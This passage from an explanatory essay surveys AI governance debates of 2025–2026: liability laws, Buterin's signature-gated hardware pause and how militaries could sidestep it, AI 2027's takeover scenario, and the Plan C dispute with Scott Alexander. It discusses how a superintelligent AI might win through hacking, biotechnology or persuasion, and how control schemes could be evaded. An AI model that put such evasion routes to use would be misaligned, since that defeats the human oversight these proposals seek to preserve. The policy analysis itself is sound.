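Legislators have mostly started with developers, the last group on Buterin's list. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. The revised Product Liability Directive makes producers pay for harm from defective products, including AI systems. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a careful company can still be liable. Victims must normally show both a defect and a causal link, but courts may presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This eases the causation problem, which Buterin's essay does not address.

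The order differs partly because European product law mainly protects people from the things they buy, so the user is often the victim, whereas Buterin was thinking of users who harm others. The directive is closer to Buterin's position on open source, because it exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model is not liable under these rules, which is broadly consistent with the tax on control, but a company that publishes one as part of its business may still be. The EU dropped a separate AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir reports renewed calls for a replacement.

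In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act, written by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is a more direct contrast. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That covers the case where Buterin's reliance on users is weakest, when an agent does something its user never asked for. But the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. Buterin hoped liability would make this kind of advance control less necessary. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

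### The September 2026 dispute

In September 2026, AI industry and political figures argued publicly over whether liability could replace regulation, though neither side was responding to Buterin. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown in AI development. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now chairs the president's science advisory council, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down if they wanted but should stop asking for favours. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his demand that they stop seeking an approval process that "supersedes product liability".

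Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause but denied that this was an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) pointed to aviation, which has both liability and regulation. He had made the same case to the US Senate in 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue because industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that old laws leave gaps. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself, but he has since come to support both liability and regulation.

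Buterin shares Sacks's preference for lawsuits over approvals and Hawley's old suspicion of regulators. But Sacks treated liability and market pressure as enough, while Buterin expected to need something else if AI became dangerous quickly. Marcus's point about delay is a serious problem for Buterin, who was asking what to do if superintelligence was five years away. A lawsuit filed after the first major accident might still be in court when superintelligence arrived. Weil answers that companies respond to the expectation of paying damages, which a statute can create before any judge rules. In early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

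## Hardware limits, military exemptions and single-lab plans, 2025 to 2026

Liability works only against people whom courts can hold liable, and that mostly excludes militaries. But Buterin thought militaries were the most likely cause of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI. He concluded from half a century of biosecurity that they would do frightening things and could easily make mistakes, and they were adopting AI quickly in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Yet a government that passes a safety law will normally exempt its own military and companies that work closely with it.

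The exemption for companies is itself a serious gap, because an AI lab with a large defence contract could escape a law meant to cover it. Lawsuits wouldn't fully close the gap, since American courts often protect contractors that build equipment to the government's specifications.

### How the hardware pause would work

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would add a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years. Nobody would use it until AI systems close to superintelligence began to do things that risked catastrophe. He thought the delay would be very valuable because a year of "wartime mode" could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

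Other people had already proposed that owners register their AI hardware and that authorities verify where it is. In Buterin's more advanced version, every new industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if it received three digital signatures each week. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would provide the signatures. Any one body could start a pause by refusing to sign, and the machines would stop within about a week.

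The signatures would not be tied to particular machines. The same three would unlock a university's machines and an army's, so the bodies could not pause only the university's. Buterin added that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone can see them. This would stop the bodies from secretly sending valid signatures to a favoured user.

A 90% cut leaves a tenth of the world's compute and a 99% cut leaves a hundredth, so Buterin also described the reduction as 10 to 100 times. A training run that would take one month on all of the world's AI hardware would take ten months after a 90% cut and more than eight years after a 99% cut. Buterin expected a reduction on this scale to decide whether a runaway AI won a fast-moving fight with the people trying to stop it.

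Buterin didn't aim for 100% because that would mean putting kill switches in consumer laptops and forcing small countries to comply. He also thought the weekly check-in would be annoying enough that people would resist any attempt to extend it to home computers. Unlike SB 1047's cost threshold, the pause would work equally well whether a company used its compute to train a model or to run the finished one.

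### Weaknesses of the design

Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start, including by accident. Suppose each body independently fails to sign one week in a thousand, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a lost key. The machines need 156 signatures a year, so the annual chance of at least one unwanted shutdown is 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. If any two signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about one in 6,400. But two bodies could then keep the machines running over the objection of the third, which might be the only one without military ties.

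In 2024 Buterin feared that factions would fight to control any authority strong enough to enforce a global pause. The three bodies would have much narrower powers than the world government he had in mind then, since they could stop everyone's machines but couldn't decide who was allowed to build what. Factions would still have a good reason to fight over the keys, because a body that could stop the world's AI by doing nothing could also threaten to do so.

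The scheme would also work only if states agreed to it, and the most powerful states have the most to give up. Buterin argued that a technical shutdown would be harder to weaken with exemptions than a legal one. That is true once a pause begins, but an army could exempt itself beforehand by ordering machines without the trusted chip. His answer was random inspection, which armies are unlikely to allow in secret data centres. An army that had cheated would own some of the most powerful AI hardware still working during a pause, so pausing increases the reward for cheating.

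Buterin estimated that whatever becomes possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, so a rule that covers only industrial hardware would be useful for about five years after the first dangerous system becomes possible. The scheme would also take time to start working, because the chips would go into new machines and owners would keep using their old ones.

Buterin preferred a pause for everyone to the hardware controls that governments already use. He said export controls on chips rested on a philosophy of "we trust our side, but not the other side". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further, arguing that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept a limit on its computing. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation. He wrote that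 if limits were necessary, "it seems better to limit everyone on an equal footing".

### From "AI 2027" to the Sanders proposal

In July 2025 Buterin replied to "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI companies soon automate their own research. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone. According to a summary by abramdemski, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Buterin accepted the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument and disputed only the final step. He considered how the AI could use biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and concluded that its victory was far from certain. He also warned against assuming that the only safe course was to help one well-behaved AI win the race, because nobody could then resist it if it turned out to be dangerous.

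The commenter objected that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any humans can think of. The objection is hard to refute, since people can prepare only for attacks they can imagine. But some defences don't require guessing the plan. Secure computers, for example, would obstruct any plan that starts with taking over other people's machines.

In December 2025 Buterin called on new AI labs to make a binding commitment not to build systems that act on their own for more than a minute. The limit fits his preference for AI that a person steers. It would allow a program that suggests the next few lines of code but rule out an agent that spends the night rewriting the whole program.

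A lab that accepted this limit would have to compete with companies already selling agents that worked alone for much longer. A minute is also a poor measure of danger, because faster chips let an AI do more in the same time and a bored user could approve each step without reading it. By Buterin's standard, a fixed number of seconds looks overfitted.

In March 2026 Buterin objected to a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt the construction of data centres. Buterin's pause would also restrict compute, but it would be used only in an emergency and would stop existing machines, whereas Sanders's halt would take effect immediately and leave existing data centres running. A halt in one country would also not provide the equal footing Buterin had asked for in 2025, since labs elsewhere could keep building.

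The same month, Buterin complained about double standards in how companies and governments invoke AI safety. Export controls, which he had criticised a year earlier, are a likely example, because a government may consider a chip too dangerous for a rival but want as many as possible at home. By the autumn he was making a similar complaint about people he admired.

### Scott Alexander's case for Plan C

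Buterin has counted Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of "AI 2027", among his top five heroes since his teens. Their dispute began with Alexander's *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026. Alexander defines SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") as the view that safety-minded companies must stop building advanced AI even if their rivals continue, that their safety-minded employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

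Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Plan C applies if governments fail to agree on one. The labs that care most about alignment, meaning that an AI's goals fit human values, would try to stay ahead of the others. They would pause together on the brink of superintelligence and do alignment research for as long as their joint lead lasted, so a two-month lead would allow a two-month pause. They would then release their AI just before a less careful competitor caught up.

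The labs would wait until the brink so that they could do the research with very advanced AIs. Alexander called the plan dangerous but found it hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause. He worried that SURA would ruin Plan C's chances while doing little or nothing for Plan A, because the race could continue without the careful labs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended SB 1047, disagreed with much of this. But in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted what he considered Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and many of the good outcomes therefore depend on Plan C. He still expected reasonable versions of SURA to help on balance, even with Plan C, though he was unsure.

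Some made-up numbers help to locate the disagreement. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% with a global pause, 40% if a careful lab finishes first and 20% if a careless one does. If the chance of a pause is 10%, the overall chance of a good outcome is 45% when the careful lab keeps racing:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the overall chance falls to 27%. To make up for this, stopping would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to about 36%. If the careful lab's own chance of success were only 25%, raising the chance of a pause to about 16% would be enough. The case for Plan C is therefore much stronger if the careful lab is a lot safer than its rivals.

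### Buterin's objections

Buterin's main objection, which has little to do with these odds, is that Plan C is almost identical in practice to a more openly domineering plan that an American technology entrepreneur had posted. In both, a group decides that powerful AI is dangerous and that its own members are the good guys, so they should build it first. Buterin (2026) made this comparison in *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, though he found Alexander's version wiser and better intentioned.

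Buterin answered with one of Alexander's own ideas. Alexander had once called violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for good and bad people, unlike logical debate, which favours whoever is right. Racing for a lead is symmetric too, because any lab can do it and most will believe they are the good ones. Buterin suggested that in an ordinary conflict both sides may have equally good reasons to think they are right, so a side that shows no mercy could lead the world to ruin.

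EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes how Buterin thought this might happen. If several labs adopted Plan C, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy and lead each lab to trust fewer people. Buterin also thought the plan relied on uncertain assumptions, including that anyone can align a powerful system at all and that the leading lab could keep control during a race.

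EconoTimes describes a harsher Plan C, in which the labs would also push for a worldwide halt. In Alexander's definition and the four-step summary in Buterin's essay, the labs pause only their own work. The difference matters because only a worldwide halt would require force against unwilling rivals. But Buterin's objection applies to the milder version too, because a few labs would still decide when to release a superintelligent AI to everyone else.

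Buterin fears concentrated power in general, not just large companies that dominate a market. In 2025 he warned against concentrating power in "a singular elite that decides what is true, false, good or evil". In the 2026 essay he called it a natural instinct to want everyone to have a share in AI, instead of leaving it "dominated by a small group of people in one country". That small group could be a ministry or an army as well as a company. His 2023 polls on monopoly were not limited to corporations either. So breaking up OpenAI wouldn't satisfy him if the resulting companies all worked for one government.

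According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin also warned that national plans to share the wealth from AI could mainly benefit citizens of an AI company's home country. Most people elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to that wealth.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied to Buterin within days, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. Alexander said that he too preferred bargains that benefit everyone, and he accepted the risk that the careful labs would fail to agree on a pause. But he denied that the better side should give up whenever a bargain fails. He wrote that war is evil, but that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender and that no country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

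Ben Pace thought these analogies left out the danger of the thing being built. In one of his own analogies, a country is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction. Another country races to do the same first, promising to use the threat to disarm its rival. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the first country should reward the second or punish it.

The better analogy depends on whether the careful lab could control what it built. Ukraine's army protects Ukraine, but a lab would protect nobody if it lost control of a superintelligent AI. Alexander's comparison is reasonable if the careful lab is much more likely than its rivals to keep control, but Pace's is closer if it is only slightly more likely.

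### Open weights, shared defences and oversight

Instead of Plan C, Buterin wants public access to models, defences spread among many organisations, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to EconoTimes. He argued that open weights would reduce the advantage of closed labs and give more people access to defensive tools. In his essay, he sympathised with open-weight labs in China and elsewhere. Critics call some of these labs "distillation attackers", a reference to training one model on the outputs of another, but Buterin found the insult hard to take seriously.

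He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights physically across several jurisdictions so that no single organisation held the complete set. This is nearly the opposite of publishing the weights. He may have meant it for people who consider open models too dangerous, since his essay's outline includes a section on what he would do if he were more worried about such models. A jurisdiction could presumably stop the model by withholding its part, just as any of the three bodies could stop the machines under the hardware pause by refusing to sign.

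Open weights fit less well with the pause. If a dangerous model were already public, a pause would slow down its users, but they would still have their copies when the machines restarted. Public models would also help careless labs catch up, leaving careful ones less time for the research that Alexander wants them to do. Buterin would presumably reply that widespread defences are safer than a short lead held by a few companies. That depends on the defences being ready in time, a difficulty he had acknowledged in January 2025. Like the hardware pause, cross-border oversight would need rival states to agree.
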